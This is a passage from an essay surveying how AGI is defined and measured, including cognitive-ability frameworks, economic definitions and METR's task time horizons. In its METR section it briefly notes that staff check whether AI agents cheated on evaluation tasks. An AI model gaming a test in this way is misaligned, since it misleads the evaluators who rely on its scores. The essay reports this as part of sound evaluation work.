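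This kind of definition also separates intelligence from economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can be worth billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. There is also a practical reason to require the full range of abilities, since Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any major faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

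### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, rates systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The levels are as follows, excluding level 0, which covers software without AI.

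| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
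| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer to people who already have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes with the task. For English writing, it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. For accounting, it would presumably be accountants. A Competent AGI would then have to match both the median accountant and the median translator, which is far more than any one ordinary adult could do. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than people at random.

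A Competent AGI has to reach the median on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and still below 100%, because no person performs consistently across every task. They require some metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but otherwise leave open which tasks to include. Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier than showing that it reaches one, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

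The levels help sort out rival claims about AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues place that claim at level 1, Legg's definition at level 2 and OpenAI's, which involves outperforming people at most paid work, at level 4. People who agree about what a system can do may therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

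The name of the first level, "Emerging AGI", leaves unclear whether systems at that level count as AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the framework as placing current systems below any level of genuine AGI, yet the original table lists ChatGPT under "Emerging AGI". The September 2025 revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its ratings of models from 2023. Todd notes that even the 2025 update puts AI at "emerging" and short of "competent", but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had rated the 2025 models.

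A more basic weakness is that generality has only two values, narrow and general. A system competent at half of all cognitive tasks would have no obvious place in the table. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree, as it does autonomy. Morris and colleagues do grade autonomy, on a scale separate from the levels of AGI, which runs from AI used as a tool to AI acting as an independent agent. They stress that greater capability allows more autonomy but doesn't require it, so a company could build an AGI and still use it only as a consultant.

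### Ten domains and one score

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, but Hendrycks and colleagues proposed something close to one in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They score each system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it largely through factor analysis. They give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at remembering word pairs are usually good at remembering stories too, a shared memory ability may explain both results. The theory has three layers: dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning; a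 smaller number of broad ones, such as reasoning and processing speed; and at the top a general factor, known as *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well in one area to do well in others. (Whether a similar factor exists across AI models is a separate statistical question.)

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains and made each worth 10 points. They tested GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

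| Domain | An example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the continent most threatened by desertification | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
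| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

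Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage, equal to the average of the ten domain scores when each is expressed as a percentage. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero, and thirteen came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not improve.

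The scale stops at the level of a proficient adult because the definition covers only what one educated person can do. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would still get 10. A large part of recent progress therefore can't affect the score.

Both scores are old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The framework consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders could reach different totals. On a general index of model capability maintained by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. That index can't be converted into an AGI score, but it shows that other models have overtaken GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't represent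 the state of AI at the end of 2026.

### What the zero for memory means

Because GPT-5's weights stayed fixed in use, it could work only with what fitted into its context window, the text a model can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows as a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. Developers can load a whole codebase into the window, but this is expensive and doesn't scale to work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Hendrycks and colleagues take the same view of web search, which compensates for a model's unreliable recall of facts and, more seriously, its lack of memory of its own experience.

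Burnell and colleagues instead want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time by any means, including built-in tools. They concede, though, that web access would spoil a test of memory for historical facts. A chatbot that saves notes about its conversations and rereads them later might pass the film test on DeepMind's approach but get little credit from a grader who considered the notes a workaround. A zero in this domain therefore depends partly on what the grader accepts as memory, which is a separate issue from whether an AGI must learn continually.

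### The jagged profile

GPT-5 gets full marks in some domains and zero in another. People's abilities are also uneven, but someone who can do calculus can almost always remember what happened yesterday.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 field experiment with management consultants popularised the word "jagged". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Jaggedness can also occur on a much smaller scale. A model may answer one question correctly but give a confident wrong answer to another that seems almost the same, or change its answer when the user rephrases the question. The ten domain scores can't capture these smaller inconsistencies because each score summarises many answers.

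Some researchers conclude that AGI is not a coherent threshold, because no single quantity rises until it reaches the human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contains a good reply. If AGI means human expert performance on every task, the definition is coherent even for a jagged system, which hasn't reached the standard everywhere yet. But it is hard to judge how much remains, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

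### When strengths cannot make up for weaknesses

An ordinary average hides this difficulty because it lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) calculates the total differently.

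Fourati uses the generalized mean. If s₁ to s_n are the domain scores, then

AGI_p = ((1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low scores. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of all n scores) replaces it there. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

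A system that scores 50 in each of two domains gets an overall score of 50 for every value of p. A system that scores 90 in one and 10 in the other gets 50 when p = 1, 40 when p = 0.5, 30 when p = 0 and 18 when p = −1.

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. This average equals the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. These are the published results, as percentages:

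| Exponent | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati has 58% for GPT-5, while the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues now publish add up to 57%.)

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage makes its geometric mean zero, however good its other scores are, and its harmonic mean cannot be calculated without dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one millionth, on a scale where 1 is the human level, and describes this value as a minimum detectable competence.

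Without that replacement, the 16% in the table would be 0%. The result also depends heavily on the floor chosen. Recalculating from the current domain scores gives a geometric mean of about 15% with Fourati's floor of one millionth, about 39% with a floor of 1%, and about 8% with a floor of one billionth. The average over the whole range changes much less, dropping only from 24% to about 22% if the zero is kept. The 16% therefore has little meaning, but the 24% is a reasonable summary of how uneven GPT-5's profile was.

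Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average rises by 3 percentage points, while its geometric mean, calculated from the current domain scores, rises from about 15% to 54%. Measures of this type rise sharply when a system goes from no ability to a little in one domain, so whether saved notes count as memory could affect the result more than several years of progress in other domains.

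Fourati argues for a strict measure because human abilities depend on one another. Limits on working memory, for example, restrict how well a person can reason, and a severe deficit in one area usually impairs the person as a whole. This argument is strong for memory but weaker for some other domains. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains, GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero because it failed the tests of rhythm, musical judgement and the sounds of words. A tone-deaf person would also fail some of these tests, but nobody would say that such a person lacked general intelligence.

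Fourati offers some outside support for the stricter measure. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% and 18% that two versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard language problems. But a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over mental abilities aren't on a common scale, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence. Fourati also applied the formula to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 67%. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's 24% because none of the 17 benchmarks tests lasting memory and, as Fourati notes, no formula can make up for an ability that the tests leave out.

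### DeepMind's cognitive framework

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 divides intelligence into ten faculties and has no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

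This list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues in ways that would affect the results. It includes metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, which has no separate domain in the 2025 framework. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) presents metacognition as one of the main things that current models lack. A person who notices a mistake can recover before it leads to others, and so may finish a long task that a machine with better skills at each step fails to finish. Speed accounts for a tenth of the 2025 score. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it separately.

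Their procedure has three stages.

1. **Test the system.** Researchers give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that the developer has never seen them and could not have trained the model on them. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.

2. **Test people.** A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school does the same tasks under the same conditions.

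3. **Draw a profile.** For each faculty, researchers work out the percentage of people that the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty in that figure.

The human sample addresses a gap in the 2025 framework, where graders had to judge for themselves what a well-educated adult could do. It also changes the comparison group. Levels of AGI used the median of skilled adults in 2023, while the 2026 paper uses the median of a broad section of the population, even though Morris and Legg worked on both papers. The newer standard is much lower for specialist knowledge, such as law or medicine.

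Scoring above the human median on all ten faculties is also a higher standard than it looks, because few people in the sample would meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would.

The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and it contains no results for real ones. Burnell and colleagues write that good tests were largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind was working with academic researchers to build such tests.

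*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) reports similar measured profiles, using its own eight dimensions. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. The systems' profiles had broadly the same shape. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest dimensions, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. The better systems did better on most dimensions but had the same relative weaknesses. If this pattern holds for later models, general progress will improve abilities across the profile without making them much more even.

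### Do human tests suit machines?

A test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. Asking people to repeat a string of digits shows how much they can hold in mind. A language model still has the digits in its context window, so the same test shows much less. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check psychological tests before using them on computers, because many might not be valid. Models may also have been trained on the test questions or very similar ones.

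Researchers can deal with the second problem more easily than the first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions to see whether a model still gets them right, and Burnell and colleagues want private tests in several formats. These precautions make it more likely that a high score reflects a real ability, but they don't show that the ability will have the same consequences as it does in people. When a person does well on a reasoning test, an employer can infer much about how the person will handle unfamiliar work, because human abilities tend to be correlated. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that such intuitions about how performance carries over from task to task are badly wrong for AI. Burnell and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established how each faculty relates to performance in real use, and recommend testing a system on the actual work before relying on it.

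The weights are also open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues weight each of the ten domains at 10% to reward breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 68%; if they made up only a tenth, it would fall to 46%. Within the domains, planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Publishing a profile of scores avoids most of this problem, but anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer still has to decide which weaknesses matter. Requiring the human level in every domain, as the 100% threshold does, removes the need for weights, but a system that fell short only in rhythm would then fail.

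The broadest objection is that a human profile is the wrong standard for a different kind of mind. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" isn't a fixed standard because people vary with their education, culture and tools. It adds that even a typical person, if researchers could agree on one, wouldn't be general in any formal sense, because people's abilities suit the environments in which they live. On this account, "human-level" describes a social comparison and can't define a theoretical property.

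DeepMind largely answers the first step by specifying its sample. The second step is correct, but a definition of AGI need not describe every possible form of intelligence. Many people who ask about AGI want to know whether a machine can do what people do, and a social comparison is the right kind for that question.

The objection is stronger against using the human list as a complete account of what a machine can do. Burnell and colleagues expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to AI. They also note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as generating images directly and perceiving their surroundings with laser measurements, which a human profile leaves out. A system could therefore fail to be an AGI by this definition because its hearing or memory is below the human level, yet change science or the economy more than a system that meets the definition.

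## AGI as the ability to do paid work

Under an economic definition, a system counts as AGI based on the work it can do, regardless of its particular mental abilities. A machine that cannot recognize rhythm could qualify, since few jobs require that ability. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already partly economic, with examples such as running a mine and piloting an aircraft.

One argument for defining AGI by paid work is that most people will experience advanced AI as a change in their job, their pay or the price of what they buy, and governments have to plan for that change whether or not psychologists agree that the machine is intelligent. Another is that employers already judge, without a theory of intelligence, whether a report or a repaired engine is good enough to pay for. Researchers can observe those judgments without settling whether a machine "really" understands. Jobs are also harder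 to prepare for than exams. A developer can train a model on thousands of reasoning puzzles, but running an office for a year involves problems that nobody wrote down in advance.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length.

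Nilsson illustrated the test with a sample of job titles from an American employment listing. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Because some of these jobs require physical work, a program without a body would fail much of the test.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as harder than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree in the same way as human students. The employment test is also harder than the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The Foresight Institute points out that the housekeeping cleaner on Nilsson's list would have to do that and much more.

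Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that people do all of these jobs. People do them collectively, but no single person could do every job on the list, so the test compares machines with a whole workforce, a much higher standard than one educated adult. However, Nilsson required only acceptable work, and systems far from passing still get a partial score, the fraction of jobs they can do.

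### The wording of OpenAI's Charter

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nearly every word of this definition can be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI has since put less weight on AGI in its principles, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes.

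"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that does excellent work only when a person divides up the job and checks each part, but the Charter doesn't say how much supervision is allowed. "Systems" is plural, so a large collection of specialised programs might together qualify as AGI, although Goertzel and Pennachin would have called that narrow AI.

The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find the same gap in company definitions generally. Morris and colleagues interpreted the phrase strictly, placing the Charter's AGI at their fourth level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The Charter also does not mention cost. A program that prepared better tax returns than an accountant but charged ten times as much would outperform the accountant in quality but struggle to find customers.

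"Economically valuable" probably means paid, but a parent who looks after a child at home does work that a nursery would charge for. "Most" also requires some way of counting, and the invented economy below shows how much the choice matters. It has one AI system and 100 workers, who all work the same hours. The last column gives the share of each job's hours in which the system does better than people.

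| Job | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Hours the system does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | 100% |
| Accountant | 10 | $100,000 | $1.0 million | 90% |
| Call-centre agent | 10 | $40,000 | $0.4 million | 100% |
| Care worker | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | 25% |
| Roofer | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million | 10% |

The system can completely take over two jobs, software development and call-centre work. If "most" means more than half, it meets some definitions and fails others, as follows.

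| Reading of "most economically valuable work" | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of job it can do completely | 2 of 5, or 40% | Fails |
| Workers in those jobs | 30 of 100, or 30% | Fails |
| Pay in those jobs | $3.4 million of $6.6 million, or 52% | Passes |
| Working hours, task by task across all jobs | 51% | Passes |
| Kinds of job it can do completely, leaving out care and roofing as physical | 2 of 3, or 67% | Passes |

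The result can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose employers use it to replace 15 of the developers, who become care workers at the usual care worker's pay. Total pay falls to $4.8 million, of which developers and call-centre agents now earn $1.15 million, or 24%. The system now fails the test by pay that it passed before, because people have moved into work it cannot do. Similarly, roughly three quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, and machines now do most of what they did, but nobody would say that farm machines do most of today's work. A definition that fixes the list of jobs at some date avoids this problem, but the jobs on the list gradually become obsolete.

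### Expert surveys and the effect of wording

Researchers who survey AI experts usually use the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI. In the largest such survey, which the AI Impacts project ran in late 2023 and published in 2024, Grace and colleagues defined it as existing when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked separately about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

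The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a difference of 69 years. In the previous survey, in 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164. These forecasts are now out of date, since the respondents made them before reasoning models existed and before agents could do a day's worth of programming.

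The difference is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come at about the same time or earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic adoption as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, though some may have read the question about full automation as including adoption.

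A more likely explanation is that the questions brought different things to mind. Before the question on full automation, respondents considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. "Every task" is more abstract, and someone who has just pictured a surgeon's working day may remember difficulties that the word "task" does not bring to mind. According to the same RAND report, changes in how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A forecast for "AGI" is therefore of little use without the exact question.

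As of early 2026, the RAND researchers knew of no later expert survey on that scale. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on training compute were then in the 2030s. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the use of AI as well as its ability. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American working hours in 2030.

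### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on AI's effect on the world, it does not require a human-like or even a general system. A set of narrow programs could meet it by making energy and medicine almost free. A machine with every human ability would not meet it if the machine cost too much to run.

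In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the same organisation, defined transformative AI more precisely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. An increase from 3% growth a year to 30%, for example, would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three. Because of the "if", the definition again depends on what the software could do, rather than on the effects it has had. Without it, nobody could say that transformative AI had arrived until the growth figures came in, which would be too late for anyone who wanted to prepare.

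Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI and measures it with an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An agent passes if an employer who has tried it out in a job decides to hire it, without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI has arrived once machines can pass the test for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay. The test settles several questions that the Charter leaves open, because it counts whole jobs, weights them by pay and uses the employer's standard. In the invented economy, the system would pass with 52%. The test is also an example of how loosely people use the term "transformative AI", because it measures an ability, and a system could have that ability without transforming the economy.

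### Tests built from professional tasks

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work of this kind. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal brief, an engineering plan or a nursing care plan. The tasks covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

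Claude Opus 4.1 did best at first, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, which appeared to put that model at or above the professional level on most of the sample. However, OpenAI had chosen occupations that people mostly do on a computer, and each task came with the necessary files and a clear request. The tasks therefore left out the work of finding out what a client wants, which can take up much of a professional's week.

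The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tested AI agents on whole projects. Its 240 projects came from freelancers who had been paid for them, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Half had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This result suggested that AI could replace almost no professionals, although another test released within a few weeks of it suggested that AI was close to matching them. The two tests covered different fields, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between a well-described task and a finished job. Both results are more than a year old at the end of 2026, so they are weak evidence about current models.

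### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.

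2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program usually scores the result. Staff look for cases where the agent cheated.

3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Take an invented agent with h = 8 hours and b = 1. It has an 80% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours, a quarter of the headline figure. The horizon also does not mean how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

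In 2025 Wijk and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

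METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models can now complete checkable tasks that would take a skilled person several working days, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

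METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the rate of growth unchanged. However, a bias that affected only the longest tasks could distort the estimated growth rate, for instance if METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, and the public data could not rule that out.

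Horizons also depend on the field. METR found that they grew at similar rates outside software but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR also compares AI with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. It therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

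The November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving on tasks that need judgement. METR rated the best evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate the rate of improvement yet.

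### The same models at work

AI companies now publish some figures on their own staff's work, which is messier than a test. OpenAI released such data that same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours, a small fraction of METR's figure for checkable tasks.

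*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at 80% reliability. It compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

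Naam is right that METR's chart overstates what a company can hand over to an agent. His exact ratios are less certain, because they rely on an extrapolation from Epoch AI's general index of capability and because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a fifth of the requests in an office were impossible or too unclear to complete, no human or AI worker could succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length. The gap at 50% is a better guide to ability than the gap at 80%, which may be more informative about how much supervision the work still needs.

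### Why ability and economic effect can diverge

The RAND report separates three stages that economic definitions tend to run together: a system can do the work, organisations adopt it, and society changes as a result. Early labour data show how large the gap between the first and last stages can be. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbots were already common in the 11 occupations studied, but average effects on pay or hours were no larger than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no such fall among their older colleagues. The two findings are compatible because firms can stop hiring beginners long before they cut anyone's pay. Both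 findings predate agents that could work for hours unaided.

The part of a job that AI cannot do limits how much automating the rest can raise output. If AI does a share *a* of the hours instantly and for free, a worker's output can rise at most by a factor of 1/(1 − a). Output can at most double if half the hours are automated, and rise at most tenfold if 90% are. The accountants in the invented economy are in the 90% case, and they keep their jobs because of the remaining tenth of their work. Cost can also delay adoption. The heaviest users among AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing charges for coding agents, Udinmwen reports, and few other employees do work that would justify such a bill. Licensing rules, legal liability and customers who want to deal with a person can add to the delay.

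The Foresight Institute argues from comparative advantage that people might keep working even if machines were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 letters or bake 20 loaves, and a person can write one letter or bake one loaf. The machine gives up five letters for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only one, so total output is higher if the person bakes. The machine would then outperform humans at all the work in this economy, as the Charter requires, while every human still had a job. The argument implies that people will have something useful to do, but not that they will earn a living wage. If anyone can cheaply build another machine, a person's loaf will sell for no more than a machine's, which may be too little to live on.

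A product can also have large economic effects without general ability, as the iPhone did. This is a problem for the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once set for AGI.

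## AGI as the ability to learn new things efficiently

Some researchers define intelligence by how well a system learns to do things it could not do before. They think that lists of mental abilities or jobs miss the point of the word "general", because they describe what a system can do when it is tested. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition already required an AGI to solve problems unknown to it when it was built, but they gave no way to measure this.

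In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence should be defined by how efficiently a system learns new things. A developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough training data or hand-written knowledge, so its skill at the task reflects what the developer supplied rather than how intelligent the system is. In the extreme case, a table of the answers to every question in an exam would get full marks but couldn't answer any other question.

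One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on about 45,000 years of simulated play and beat the world champions in 2019, in a version of the game limited to a small part of its characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won more than 99% of those games, but within days some players who were not champions had found strategies that beat it reliably. A professional who has played for 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of play, can adapt to a new strategy after losing to it once or twice.

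Making the list of skills longer doesn't remove the difficulty, because a developer can prepare a system for a thousand skills one at a time. The system's performance on those skills then doesn't predict how well it will do on a task outside the list.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to avoid fixed lists in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formula, "wide range" means every environment a computer could simulate.

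An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well it is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives its next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
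- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ over its whole life.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference machine. This length is known as Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
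- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are larger for simpler environments, in keeping with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. They also keep the infinite sum finite.

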